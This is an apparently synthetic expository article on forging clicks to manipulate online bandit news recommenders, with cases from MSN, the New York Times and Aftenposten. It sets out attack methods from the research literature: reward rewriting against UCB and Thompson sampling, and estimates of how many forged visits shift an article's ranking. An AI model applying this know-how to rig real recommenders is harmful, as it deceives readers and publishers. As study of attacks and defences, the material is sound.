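# Forged clicks against news and content recommenders that learn online: attacks, detection and the evidence from live systems

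## How a recommender learns from clicks

A news recommender is software that chooses which articles a website shows to each reader. On many sites it learns from readers' clicks as they arrive, so a story that draws clicks at noon can hold the top of the page a few minutes later. This speed suits news, but the clicks come from outside the site, and anyone who can forge them can distort what the software learns about readers' preferences. Much of the research on such forgery concerns bandit algorithms, a family of learning methods that repeatedly pick one of several options, get the result only for that option, and learn from it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines, each with its own unknown payout, can find the best one only by paying to try them.

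### Why news sites use bandits

Older recommenders often rely on collaborative filtering, which suggests to a reader what people with a similar history have liked. News articles don't stay current long enough for many readers' histories to overlap, so last week's clicks are little help in recommending this morning's stories. On the Yahoo front page, according to lecture slides by Agarwal (2011), who helped to build its recommender, an article lived for 6 to 24 hours and came from a pool of 30 to 50 that editors kept refreshing. In *Kairos*, a design for regional news sites, Hertsch (2026) cites studies that place most interactions within 48 hours of publication and argues that collaborative filters often need longer than that to gather enough data. An article's click rate also changes during its short life, as Agarwal and Chen (2010) showed with two days of click-rate curves from the Yahoo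 front page.

A bandit starts learning afresh with each new article. Each article in the pool is called an arm, meaning an option the algorithm can pick. An impression is one showing of an article to one reader. Each impression yields a reward, which the site usually records as 1 if the reader clicks and 0 if not. An article's click-through rate is its clicks divided by its impressions. The log covers only the articles the site showed, so if a reader saw the election story instead of the football result, the site has no record of whether they would have clicked on the football result.

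The algorithm has to use some impressions to learn about articles whose appeal is still uncertain. This is called exploration, and showing the article with the best record so far is called exploitation. Too little exploration leaves the site with unreliable click rates, as Agarwal and Chen put it, and too much leaves little traffic for the articles that get the most clicks.

Theorists score an algorithm by its regret, the reward lost compared with always picking the best arm. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, a textbook with a news site as a running example, defines it as

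R(T) = μ* · T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

where T is the number of impressions, μ* is the true click-through rate of the best article, and μ(a_t) is the true rate of the article shown at impression t. If the best article draws clicks from 4% of readers and the site shows one that draws 2%, each such impression adds 0.02 to the regret. Two thousand of them cost the site 40 clicks.

### Three rules for picking the next article

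Epsilon-greedy, the easiest rule to describe, shows an article at random with a small probability ε, say 0.1, and otherwise shows the one with the highest recorded click-through rate. If two articles have click-through rates of 4% and 2% and ε is 0.1, the worse one gets 5% of impressions indefinitely, and the site loses one click per 1,000 impressions. Slivkins shows that shrinking ε at the right pace keeps regret to roughly T^(2/3).

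UCB, short for upper confidence bound, replaces the random share with a bonus for uncertainty. In the original version, UCB1, each article gets the score

recorded click-through rate + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of impressions the article has had, t is the number of impressions of all articles so far, and ln is the natural logarithm. The site shows the article with the highest score. The bonus is large for a new article and shrinks as impressions accumulate, while for an article that has dropped out of sight it creeps upward with ln t, so the article eventually gets another try.

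The guarantee for this method assumes that every article's true click rate lies within one bonus of its recorded rate. This holds with very high probability for honest clicks, each an independent draw from a fixed distribution. The best article's score is then at least its true rate, μ*. Any other article's score is at most its true rate plus two bonuses, so it can be picked only if its true rate is within two bonuses of μ*. Its bonus shrinks with every impression, so a bad article soon stops being picked. An article whose true rate is Δ below μ* gets at most about 8 ln T / Δ² impressions, and with K articles regret grows no faster than about √(K T ln T). Forged clicks are not draws from any reader's behaviour, and enough of them can move an article's recorded rate much more than one bonus away from its true rate, so the guarantee no longer holds.

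Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores at random, but it shows each article with a probability equal to the chance, given the data so far, that the article is the best. For each article, the site keeps a Beta distribution over possible click-through rates, with parameters 1 + clicks and 1 + non-clicks. The distribution starts flat and narrows as data arrive. At each impression, the algorithm draws one random rate from every article's distribution and shows the article with the highest draw. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 82%, 0% and 18%. Epsilon-greedy would split its random tries evenly and spend a third of them on the second arm, which 1,000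 tries have already ruled out.

Thompson sampling's randomness helps when clicks reach the model late. Sites often update the model in batches, several times an hour or overnight, and between updates UCB makes the same choice every time. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li simulated a changing pool of ten articles over a million impressions. When feedback arrived every 1,000 impressions instead of immediately, UCB's regret rose from 24,145 to 226,220 and Thompson sampling's from 9,105 to 59,256. The simulated articles drew clicks about half the time, far more than real headlines do, so the relative regret is more useful than the totals.

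### Article A and article B

For example, a site might have two articles, A and B. A has 400 clicks in 10,000 impressions and B has 40 in 2,000, so their recorded click-through rates are 4% and 2%. Epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.1 shows A 95% of the time. Thompson sampling shows A almost always, because the click-through rate it randomly draws for B exceeds the one it draws for A fewer than once in 100,000 impressions.

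UCB1 shows B. With t at 12,000, A's bonus is √(2 × 9.39 / 10,000), or 4.33 percentage points, and B's is √(2 × 9.39 / 2,000), or 9.69 points. Adding these to their click rates of 4% and 2% gives A a score of 8.33% and B a score of 11.69%. If readers keep clicking at the same rates, UCB1 will show B for roughly 2,700 more impressions before it shows A again.

The UCB1 bonus is this generous because its derivation allows for any reward between 0 and 1, and clicks that come 4% of the time scatter much less than that. Chapelle and Li used a tighter bound that takes the recorded rate p into account, with the score

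p + √(2pL / n) + 2L / n, where L = ½ ln t.

On the same records it gives the slot to A.

| | Article A | Article B |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Clicks | 400 | 40 |
| Recorded click-through rate | 4.00% | 2.00% |
| UCB1 bonus | 4.33 points | 9.69 points |
| UCB1 score | 8.33% | **11.69%** |
| Tighter bonus | 0.71 points | 1.44 points |
| Tighter score | **4.71%** | 3.44% |

Both rows of scores come from "UCB", but they give different results for the same two-to-one difference in clicks. How much a site explores depends at least as much on the size of the bonus, which operators tune, as on which rule it uses.

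### LinUCB: learning about readers as well

A single click-through rate per article doesn't account for differences between readers. A contextual bandit chooses articles using information about the reader or the moment as well. Slivkins traces the use of bandits for news to work at Yahoo, where Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) introduced the algorithm LinUCB in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*. LinUCB describes each visit by a list of numbers x, the features, and assumes that the chance of a click on an article is a weighted sum of them, xᵀθ, where θ is an unknown list of weights for that article.

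For every article the site keeps two running totals. The matrix V starts as the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and each impression adds x xᵀ to it. The vector b starts at zero, and each click adds x to it. The estimated weights are then

θ̂ = V⁻¹ b

This is ridge regression: an ordinary least-squares fit with a penalty, supplied by the starting identity matrix, that holds the weights near zero until data pull them away. The site shows the article with the highest value of

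xᵀθ̂ + α √(xᵀ V⁻¹ x)

The left-hand term predicts this reader's click rate. The right-hand term is the uncertainty bonus, which shrinks only for the kinds of reader who have already seen the article. A story shown 50,000 times to young readers in cities can still carry a large bonus for a retired rural reader. If the recommender has no information about the reader, x is the number 1 and the formula becomes clicks / (n + 1) plus α / √(n + 1), which is in effect a plain UCB rule.

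The constant α sets how much the site explores. Li and colleagues derive a safe value from theory but note that it may be too large in practice. They chose theirs by trying values on a day of logged clicks. In the example above, a bonus of α / √n favours A when α is below about 1.6 and B when it is above.

They also built a hybrid version, in which some weights are common to all articles. A click on one story then changes the predictions for others, which helps when a new article has almost no record of its own. But a false click also distorts the predictions for other stories.

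### The gain at Yahoo

*Online Models for Content Optimization*, by Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, describes a learning system that Yahoo had already put into service. It chose articles from the editors' pool for hundreds of millions of visits a day and drew significantly more clicks than editors choosing by hand. Li and colleagues asked how much more a site could gain by learning about individual readers.

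Li and colleagues tested their rules for choosing articles on the highlighted article in the Today Module, the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page. For a random sample of visits in May 2009, the site picked that article at random and logged whether the reader clicked. Li and colleagues reduced more than 1,000 raw attributes of each reader, such as age band, location and past behaviour on Yahoo's sites, to six numbers. They tuned each rule on one day of the log and ran it once on a later week with about 36 million events.

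Li and colleagues tested the rules on logged visits instead of live readers, using replay evaluation. They stepped through the log, kept only the events where the rule's pick matched the article the site had shown, and let the rule learn from those. Because the logged picks were uniformly random, they could prove that the kept events have the same distribution as live traffic, provided visits are independent and drawn from a single distribution. The table gives click-through rates as multiples of the rate for random picks, and the gain over epsilon-greedy without reader information.

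| Rule | All data | Gain | 1% of data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, no reader information | 1.596 | | 1.234 | |
| UCB, no reader information | 1.594 | 0% | 1.354 | 9.7% |
| Epsilon-greedy, separate weights per article | 1.769 | 10.8% | 1.262 | 2.3% |
| LinUCB, separate weights per article | 1.795 | 12.5% | 1.382 | 12.0% |
| LinUCB, hybrid | 1.730 | 8.4% | 1.482 | 20.1% |

The 12.5% gain in the paper's abstract comes mostly from using information about the reader, since epsilon-greedy with the same information gained 10.8%. Careful exploration helps when data are scarce. With 1% of the data, epsilon-greedy gained almost nothing from reader information, while the hybrid LinUCB gained a fifth. A small site, or a large one with thousands of articles, is closer to the 1% case.

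In a follow-up, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2011) compared replay with live traffic. For a policy running live in November 2009, replay came very close to the actual click-through rates, article by article and day by day. They then ran three epsilon-greedy learning models live, each on about two million visits a day or more. Unlogged business rules, such as an editor's order to show a story at a given hour, shifted the absolute figures by similar factors for all three models, so comparisons between them held up. LinUCB was not among the models tested live, and its 12.5% figure remains a result on logged data.

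### The learner collects its own data

Each of these rules learns from records that its own earlier picks produced. An ordinary prediction model, such as one that forecasts rain, does not affect the data it learns from. Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* that a recommender's log is necessarily biased towards whatever the current algorithm tends to show.

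Bad luck alone can make an error last. Russo and colleagues simulated a purely greedy rule, with no exploration, on three arms that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If the rule starts with the worst arm and that arm succeeds twice, its estimate rises above the 50% that the untried arms start from. Further tries settle the estimate near 70%, still above 50%, so the rule never tries the others. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives the general result that the greedy rule can underrate the best arm after a single pull and never return to it, so its regret generally grows in proportion to time.

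Forged feedback, meaning any recorded click or non-click that does not reflect a real reader's interest, can create the same error on purpose. Its effect depends heavily on whether it raises or lowers an article's recorded click rate. Suppose readers really do click on articles A and B at 4% and 2%. If someone adds 100 fake impressions of B, all with clicks, B's recorded rate jumps to 6.7% and a greedy site switches to B. The site then collects the real data that corrects the error, because readers who see B click at 2%, and after about 2,800 impressions B's recorded rate falls back below A's.

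Suppose instead that 250 of A's 400 clicks are logged as non-clicks. A's recorded rate drops to 1.5%, below B's 2%, so the recommender switches to B. Under the greedy rule the switch is permanent, because A's record can't change while nobody sees A. Epsilon-greedy with ε at 0.1 still shows A to one reader in 20, but it needs about 50,000 page views to correct the record and loses about 950 clicks in the process. UCB1, with its wasteful bonus, needs about 13,000 page views. The tighter bonus, which made the more sensible choice on honest data, doesn't show A even once for roughly half a million page views. The Yahoo front page received many times that number each day, but on a regional site the article would be out of date before it was shown again.

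## The path of a click and who can forge one

The calculations with articles A and B assumed that someone had changed the site's records. How hard that is depends on the route a click takes from the reader's browser to the model and on who can interfere along the way. The fullest public description of such a route is for the Decision Service, which Microsoft built to run contextual bandits for many kinds of application and used on the home page of its news portal, MSN.

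### A click on the MSN home page

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a loop in which the system chooses an article, logs the choice and the reader's response, learns from the log, and deploys the new model.

When a reader opens the home page, MSN's server collects the context, which for a logged-in reader includes age, location and the topics of stories they have clicked on before, and for anyone else only location. Editors have already selected a pool of articles, typically a few dozen. To fill the most prominent slot in a segment of the page, the server 67% of the time picks the article that the current model ranks highest for this reader, and otherwise picks one at random from the pool. It then logs an event ID, the context, the chosen article and the probability with which it chose that article.

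If the reader clicks, the browser itself reports this to the service. In Agarwal and colleagues' example, the report consists of the event ID and a reward of 1. The log uses the ID to find the matching decision and joins the two into one training record. If the reader doesn't click, no report arrives, and at MSN the log records a reward of 0 10 minutes after the choice.

Every record waits the full 10 minutes, even when the click comes after two seconds. Otherwise, articles that draw quick clicks would reach the learner first and look better than they are. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this on a day of MSN data by moving the clicks on two popular articles ahead of the rest. The model then appeared to perform 1.3 times as well in training as it did on held-out data.

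MSN's servers receive a new model every five minutes. If a reader sees an article at 12:00 and clicks on it at 12:01, the learner gets the record at about 12:10, and other readers' pages reflect the click by about 12:15. A forged click takes the same route, so in this example the operator has about nine minutes to reject it before the learner uses it. The learner gets the record about 10 minutes after the article is shown, so a later click leaves less time. Even a few minutes can be enough for a check that would be too slow to run while a page loads.

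The effect of a forged click probably fades within a day or two. MSN resets its learning rate every day so that the model stays sensitive to new data. Old models also go stale quickly. A model trained on one day's clicks and then left alone drew 73% as many clicks on the second day as a model trained on that day's data, and 46% as many on the third. But a news story is usually over by then too, so the effect can still last as long as the story does.

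### Why the log needs the probability

The server records the probability of each choice so that the learner can correct for the log's bias towards the articles it already favours. To estimate how a different rule for choosing articles would have performed, the learner keeps the events where that rule would have made the same choice, as in replay evaluation, and computes

estimated click-through rate = (1/N) × Σ r / p

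where N is the number of events in the log, r is the reward of a kept event and p is the probability of the choice. Replay evaluation at Yahoo needed uniformly random choices, and dividing by p removes that requirement.

With 20 articles in the pool and MSN's settings, the favoured article is shown with probability 0.67 + 0.33/20, or about 69%, and every other article with probability 1.65%. A click on the favoured article therefore counts as about one and a half clicks, and a click on any other article as about 61. These weights average out to the right answer over many honest readers, but a forged click on a rarely shown article also counts as about 61.

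Agarwal and colleagues use the same estimate as a safeguard. The service compares the current model in real time with a simple baseline, such as the editors' own ordering. If the model falls behind, an operator can return to an earlier one or trigger an alert. In 2016 several customers planned such alerts, but none had them in production. The alerts would help against bugs and sudden changes in readers' interests but would do little against forged clicks, because the estimate counts those clicks as successes and a model that learned from them looks better than before.

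### An outsider can click only on what the site shows

If a site only counted incoming clicks for each article, anyone could send any number of clicks for any article. Joining clicks to logged impressions prevents this, because a click report without a valid event ID matches no logged decision and never becomes a training record. An outsider can get a valid ID only by loading a page, and can't use it to credit a different article, because the server looks up the article it chose in its own record.

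The join proves only that the site showed the article to some browser, which may have no person in front of it. It also protects rarely shown articles less well than one might expect. Suppose 10,000 genuine readers visit a site with MSN's settings and 20 articles. They click on A, the most popular article, 4% of the time and on B 2% of the time. The site shows A to about 6,865 of them and B to about 165, so B gets about three clicks. An outsider then loads the page 200 times and clicks only when B appears. B appears about three times, and those three clicks raise its recorded click rate to 3.9%. A appears about 137 times without a click, which lowers its rate to 3.9% as well.

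In general, the outsider needs about as many visits as the gap between the two click rates multiplied by the number of genuine visits, here 0.02 × 10,000, or 200. The number of articles in the pool does not affect the result, because a larger pool gives the outsider fewer chances to click on B but also leaves B with a proportionally smaller record of genuine visits to outweigh. An article that has spent time in the top slot has a longer record and is harder to move. The calculation also assumes a separate record for each article, whereas MSN's model learns weights that apply to many articles at once.

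Under this rule, an attacker needs more forged visits on a busier site. MSN gets thousands of requests a second. At 1,000 a second, closing a two-point gap in an hour's data would take 72,000 forged visits. The media site Complex, which also used the Decision Service, had about 35,000 events a day, so 700 forged visits would close the same gap in a full day's data.

Editors complicate the join when they lock a story into a slot, because the reader then sees something other than the article the algorithm picked. If the site logs the locked story with the probability of the algorithm's choice, the correction will be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this mistake in 10% of MSN's training records, and the model's estimated performance in training differed from its performance on held-out data by a factor of three. With correct records, the two were always within 5% of each other. The Decision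 Service avoids the error by logging the choice when the algorithm makes it.

### Browser reports and server reports

Microsoft later sold the same idea as a cloud service called Azure Personalizer, which Vowpal Wabbit's *ICML session page* (2019) describes as the result of a partnership between Microsoft's research and cloud divisions. A site sent Personalizer a list of articles and the context, got back the one to show the reader, and later sent a reward for that event. Microsoft's *Personalizer API* requires the site's subscription key with each reward. On MSN, readers' browsers reported clicks directly, but an outsider without the key could not send a reward to Personalizer. They would have to get a false click past the site's own server, which could check the account and the visit first. That server usually learns of clicks from the browser, however, so an attacker could still send it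 false ones.

According to Microsoft's *Personalizer terminology*, the customer also chose how long to wait for a reward, what to record if none came, and how to combine several rewards for one event. If a site added them together, one page view could supply the reward of several clicks. Personalizer also let a site mark a decision as inactive when the reader might never see the result, and such events didn't affect the model.

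After finding forged clicks, an operator could repair a model more easily in the Decision Service than in Personalizer. The Decision Service stores every model with an ID and records the order in which the learner processed events, so engineers can rerun the training exactly. Agarwal and colleagues used this to trace bugs, and an operator could use it to retrain without the suspect records. Microsoft's *Data and privacy for Personalizer* explains that Personalizer kept overwriting its model without automatically saving older versions. It deleted logged data after seven days by default, and customers couldn't read that data directly unless they had set up a copy in their own storage.

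Microsoft stopped accepting new Personalizer customers in September 2023, and its *Ending Support in 2026* lists 1 October 2026 as the service's retirement date. It advised customers to move to learning-loop, an open-source version. A site that switches runs the loop itself and becomes responsible for checking the clicks that enter it.

### How much of the page clicks control

Forged clicks can affect only what the algorithm controls, and news organisations keep much of the page for their editors. The New York Times publishes more than 250 stories a day and has room for 50 to 60 on its home page. Zhen Yang, a data scientist at the newspaper, explained in Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024) that algorithms help to fill nearly half the home page. The Times frequently uses a contextual bandit there, which works inside modules, blocks such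 as the features section at the top right of the page.

Each module goes through three stages. Editors choose a pool of stories, or set the rules for an automatic query that does so. The bandit then ranks the pool, often with a score for editorial importance factored in. Finally, the site applies the newsroom's rules. Editors can pin a story to the top for all readers, or boost it so it starts at the top and moves down at a rate they set. Exposure minimums guarantee every story a certain number of impressions before the bandit's ranking applies.

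At the Times, forged clicks could therefore raise a story within its module, but they couldn't get it into the pool, into another module or above a pinned story. Under another newsroom rule, the site moves stories a reader has already read down that reader's list. This incidentally slows forgery, because an automated account sees less of a story after clicking on it. Exposure minimums guarantee honest readers a chance to see an article, but they also give forgers the same chance to click on it.

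*Algorithmic Recommendations at The New York Times*, a June 2019 talk by Coenen, described a bandit that retrained every 15 minutes and chose stories by Thompson sampling. One version learned each article's appeal separately for seven regions of the United States and six abroad. Under the rule above, a forger then has to outweigh the genuine visits from only one region instead of the whole readership. Many Times readers had no account, so the site had little or no history with which to compare their behaviour.

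Schibsted, a Norwegian media group, uses a different method at the newspaper Aftenposten, which has about 700,000 online readers a day. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, tested it on about 58,000 subscribers over 34 days, and Aftenposten then adopted it. Editors place the first four articles by hand, plus three or four others further down, and choose the pool for the rest. An algorithm fills up to 90% of the front page. It gives every article a score made up of four parts:

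| Part of the score | Weight | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 40% | Clicks within a recent period |
| Recency | 20% | Publication time and a news value set by journalists |
| Performance | 20% | Click-through rate on the front page |
| Personal relevance | 20% | Clicks by this subscriber and others like them |

This system has no mechanism for exploring uncertain articles and logs no probabilities, so it is not a bandit, but 80% of its score depends on clicks. The personal part is the hardest for an outsider to influence, because the newspaper trains it only on paying subscribers' clicks on articles with at least 100 clicks. Holzleitner and colleagues mention no such restriction for popularity, which has twice the weight. Popularity is also a plain count of clicks, which doesn't require a logged impression for each click.

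Other recent systems use clicks to make broader choices. The bandit in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) sets the mix of music and podcasts for each listener on Spotify's Home page. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American retailer Target used LinUCB to choose and order seven of 18 recommendation modules on product pages. Click-through rates on the website rose by 4.9% in a live test of almost two weeks. Fake clicks could push a module such as "Users also viewed" up the page, but this would do little for the seller of any one product. News recommenders choose among individual articles, so an article's writers and publisher profit directly when it moves up.

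| System | Bandit? | What the algorithm decides | How often it learns | Filtering of clicks described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSN (2016) | Yes | Order of articles in two segments of the home page, except where editors lock a slot | Every 5 minutes | None |
| New York Times (2024) | Yes, in many modules | Order of stories within modules; algorithms help fill nearly half the page | Every 15 minutes (in 2019) | None |
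| Aftenposten (2026) | No, a weighted score | Up to 90% of front-page articles | Personal part every 3 hours | Removal of bots from test results |
| Times of India (undated) | No, collaborative filtering | The feed, apart from key positions such as the top five | In real time | None |
| Target (2026) | Yes | Which 7 of 18 modules appear, and their order | Daily | None |

The Times of India entry comes from the Online News Association's *How The Times of India Brings Real-Time Personalization*. Its recommender reacts at once to clicks, scrolling and time on the page, and regularly resets readers' preferences so that old interests don't dominate. The resets would also eventually remove the effects of forged behaviour. However, because the recommender updates instantly, the operator has no delay in which to check a click, as MSN does.

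### What operators write about forged clicks

Most of these publications don't mention forged clicks. Agarwal and colleagues discuss late clicks, lost data, software bugs and breaking news, but not forged clicks. Yang's article on the Times covers newsroom concerns at length but doesn't mention them either. Nor do Rath and colleagues, although most visitors to the pages they studied weren't logged in.

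Before analysing their test, Holzleitner and colleagues removed accounts that produced implausibly many events per minute, bursts of actions within two seconds, or repeated clicks on old articles. They did this even though all the accounts belonged to paying subscribers using the mobile app, among whom one would expect few bots. But they cleaned the data to measure the test's results, and don't mention applying the same rules to the clicks that feed the live ranking. They also advise publishers to monitor their metrics regularly so that journalists can't game the system for short-term gains. An older set of Netflix slides includes a step called "Filter for relevant member activity" before the join, but doesn't specify what the filter removes.

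Microsoft advised Personalizer customers against rewarding clicks alone, because the system would then optimize for clicks at the expense of everything else. It suggested measures such as whether the reader spent enough time to read the article. Such measures address clickbait but would make forgery only slightly harder, because reading time also comes from the browser. In the same guidance, Microsoft defines Personalizer's performance as the sum of the rewards it receives, so a successful campaign of fake clicks would raise its measured performance.

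The sites may have defences that they don't describe. Large publishers have a reason to keep their filters secret, and a separate team may remove suspicious traffic before it reaches the recommender. But outsiders can't tell from the companies' accounts whether the clicks that train the model have been checked in this way.

### Who might forge clicks

Research on forged feedback mostly studies reward rewriting, in which the attacker changes the recorded reward of genuine impressions, and fake-click injection, in which the attacker adds fabricated records and leaves genuine ones alone. Which attack is realistic depends on who the attacker is.

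| Attacker | What they can see | Articles they can affect | Can they alter genuine records? | What limits them | Formal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with automated accounts | Pages the site serves to those accounts | Any the site shows to those accounts | No | Number of believable accounts and visits; traffic filters | Fake-click injection |
| Author or publisher boosting their own article | The same, and often audience figures for their own work | Mainly their own | No | Few accounts; risk to contract and reputation | Fake-click injection with one target article |
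| Rival | Public pages | Competing articles, by loading pages without clicking | No | A single non-click has little effect | Injection of fake non-clicks |
| Malware on real readers' devices | Everything the reader sees, including logged-in pages | Any the site shows to those readers | Yes, for those devices | Number of infected devices | Reward rewriting on a share of impressions |
| Organised real readers | Their own pages | Any the site shows to them | No | Number of people and their patience | Fake-click injection from genuine accounts |
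| Insider with access to the log | All records, possibly the model | All | Yes | Access rights and audits | Reward rewriting; also injection |

The join considerably narrows the first type of attack in the table. An outsider can't add a record for an article of their choice whenever they like, because the recommender decides what they see. A mathematical model that gives the attacker this freedom describes an insider, or a site without a join.

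Writers can change how the recommender rates a story without forging clicks, by rewording it. The Decision Service can generate descriptions of an article automatically from its text, for example through sentiment analysis, and the model learns which descriptions draw clicks. Such rewording is ordinary editing, and the Times automatically alerts its editors when a headline or summary in a module changes.

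Demoting a rival's article is much harder than promoting one's own. In the original records, A has 400 clicks in 10,000 impressions and B has 40 in 2,000. To raise B to 4%, an attacker needs to add 42 impressions, all with clicks. To lower A to 2%, they need to add 10,000 impressions without clicks, which takes about 14,600 page loads if the site shows A on 69% of visits. Each added non-click barely changes the model's estimate because readers already ignore a typical headline more than nine times out of ten. An attacker who can rewrite A's existing records could get the same drop by changing only 200 clicks to non-clicks.

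The same imbalance applies to malware. If infected browsers click on B whenever it appears, the attacker needs about 2% of readers' devices to double B's rate from 2% to 4%. To halve A's rate by blocking genuine clicks, the attacker needs half of all devices. As the example of A's lost clicks showed, pushing a good article down under a greedy rule does more lasting damage than pushing a weak one up, but it is also much harder for anyone without access to the log.

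Organised readers are the hardest group to define. Someone who opens a story because a campaign asked them to produces forged feedback, since the click doesn't reflect interest in the story, but someone who follows a friend's tip may be curious about it. On a site that joins clicks to impressions, a shared link is of limited use to such a campaign, because the bandit learns nothing from readers who didn't click on the article in the recommender's slot. A popularity count like Aftenposten's might still include those readers, depending on which clicks the newspaper counts.

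Insiders can change more than the rewards. Agarwal and colleagues reproduced several accidental errors they had met in practice. When they replaced the browsing history in 20% of the training records with default values, the model's estimated performance differed from its real performance by a factor of 1.2. When they left readers' demographic details in the training data but removed them at decision time, the factor was 2.4. The clicks were correct in both cases, so an audit of the log that checks only for false clicks would miss this kind of tampering. Audits also have to cover the context and the probabilities.

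## Attacks that rewrite genuine rewards

Most of the theory on attacking bandits assumes that the attacker can edit the click log, which gives them far more power than an outsider who can only send clicks. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) sets out the model that most later papers use. In each round, the algorithm picks an article and a reader clicks on it or doesn't. The attacker sees the choice and the reward, and may change the reward before the algorithm receives it.

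The attacker wants the algorithm to show a target article that isn't the best one. The attack cost is the total amount by which they change the rewards, so turning one click into a non-click costs 1. An attack over T rounds succeeds if the algorithm picks the target in all but o(T) rounds and the cost is also o(T). A quantity is o(T) if its share of T shrinks towards zero as T grows, so √T is o(T) but 1% of T isn't. Without the cost limit, the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could produce any result by rewriting every reward.

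### Lower the rivals, leave the target alone

An attacker who knew every article's true click rate could lower the reward each time the algorithm picked a rival article, by just enough to bring the rival's average below the target's. The target would then be the best article in the data that reach the algorithm. A good bandit algorithm picks inferior articles only about log T times in T rounds, so the total amount the attacker has to subtract is also of order log T. The lower the algorithm's regret, the smaller this total.

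Raising the target's rewards would require a much larger total change. If the attack works, the target is on the page in nearly every round, so the attacker would have to keep adding to its rewards for as long as the attack lasted. The total change would then grow in proportion to T.

An attacker who doesn't know the click rates might subtract the same amount from every rival's reward. Jun and colleagues prove that this works only if the amount exceeds the largest gap in click rate between a rival and the target. Guessing too high alters the rewards more than necessary. Their own attacks instead estimate the gaps from the rewards as they arrive.

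### Why UCB falls at a cost of order log T

Jun and colleagues attack a version of UCB that gives each article the score

recorded average + 3σ √(ln t / N)

where N is the number of times the algorithm has picked the article and σ measures how widely rewards scatter around their mean. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ can be set to ½, which makes the bonus almost the same as UCB1's. The argument also needs a margin of error for honest averages,

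β(N) = √( (2σ² / N) ln(π² K N² / 3δ) )

where K is the number of articles. With probability at least 1 − δ, every article's average before the attack stays within β(N) of its true rate at all times. The proof then has four steps.

1. Each time the algorithm picks a rival, the attacker lowers that reward just enough to leave the rival's average at least 2β + Δ₀ below the target's average. The attacker chooses Δ₀, and β here is the target's margin of error.
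2. The attacker never touches the target's rewards, so its average can later fall by at most 2β. The rival's average can't change until the algorithm picks it again, so it stays at least Δ₀ below the target's.
3. UCB therefore picks the rival again only if the rival's bonus is larger than Δ₀. Solving 3σ √(ln t / N) > Δ₀ for N gives N < 9σ² ln t / Δ₀². Over T rounds, the algorithm picks each rival at most 2 + 9σ² ln T / Δ₀² times.
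4. The average change per pick is at most the true gap between the rival and the target, plus Δ₀, plus a few margins of error. Multiplying this by the number of picks gives a total cost of order log T.

UCB's shrinking bonus therefore limits how much the attacker has to do, because UCB tries a rival arm with a falsified average less often over time, leaving fewer chances to correct the average. In a simulation of 10 million rounds with two arms, UCB picked the worse arm 156 times without the attack and in all but two rounds with it. The same approach made epsilon-greedy pick the worse arm 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds, up from 6.

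### Fewer and larger changes

Jun and colleagues left open whether log T was the lowest possible cost. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, showed that it isn't. Suppose the attacker lets UCB pick a rival c times and then wants it never to come back before round T. The rival's average has to sit below the target's by the size of its bonus, 3σ √(ln T / c). If the true gap is Δ, the total cost is about

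c × (Δ + 3σ √(ln T / c)) = cΔ + 3σ √(c ln T)

This rises with c, so the attacker changes rewards least by sharply lowering the rival's recorded reward at its first pick, which takes a change of order √(log T). An attacker who doesn't know T can't tell how large that change needs to be. Zuo's attack therefore makes the gap grow exponentially with the number of picks, which limits each rival to about ½ ln ln T picks, rounded up, or two picks in a million rounds.

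In Zuo's simulations of a million rounds, the learner picked no rival to the target item more than twice. With σ and the true gap both at 1, Zuo's attack on UCB changed rewards by a total of 15.9, compared with 241.7 for the attack by Jun and colleagues. Zuo's attack also succeeded against Thompson sampling, which Jun and colleagues' paper hadn't covered, with a total change of 19.7.

Zuo also proved that no attacker can succeed with much smaller changes to the rewards. If the attacker changes rewards by a total of less than about Δ + 0.22σ √(ln T) − 1 against UCB, then with probability 0.9 the algorithm still picks the better of two arms in more than one round in 26. Against epsilon-greedy with an exploration rate that falls in proportion to 1/t, the minimum total is higher, of order log T, because the algorithm shows rivals at random about log T times, whatever their record, and the attacker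 has to lower the rewards from those picks too.

Many sites never reduce their exploration. In the example with articles A (4%) and B (2%), an attacker who wants to keep epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) preferring B must erase half of A's clicks, or one click per 1,000 impressions, for as long as the attack lasts. At MSN's settings, no article in a pool of 20 can get more than about 69% of impressions. No attack on such a site can therefore succeed under the formal definition, although 69% of the top slot's impressions would still be useful to an attacker.

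### Attackers who know less

The attacks on UCB and Thompson sampling rely on each algorithm's exact rule. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) presents an attack that works without knowing the rule. The attacker records the true rewards and uses them to estimate the largest plausible gap between each rival and the target. Whenever the algorithm picks a rival, the attacker subtracts that amount from the reward. Liu and Shroff prove that, against any algorithm with regret of order log T, this attack succeeds with a total change to the rewards of order log T. In their simulations against UCB, it changed the rewards by much more in total than the attack designed for UCB did.

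However, the proof may not cover every algorithm. Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, point out that the attacker's estimates change over time, and so do the rewards that reach the algorithm. Ordinary regret guarantees assume fixed distributions and generally don't apply to data that drift. The attack still worked in their experiments, so the gap is in the proof.

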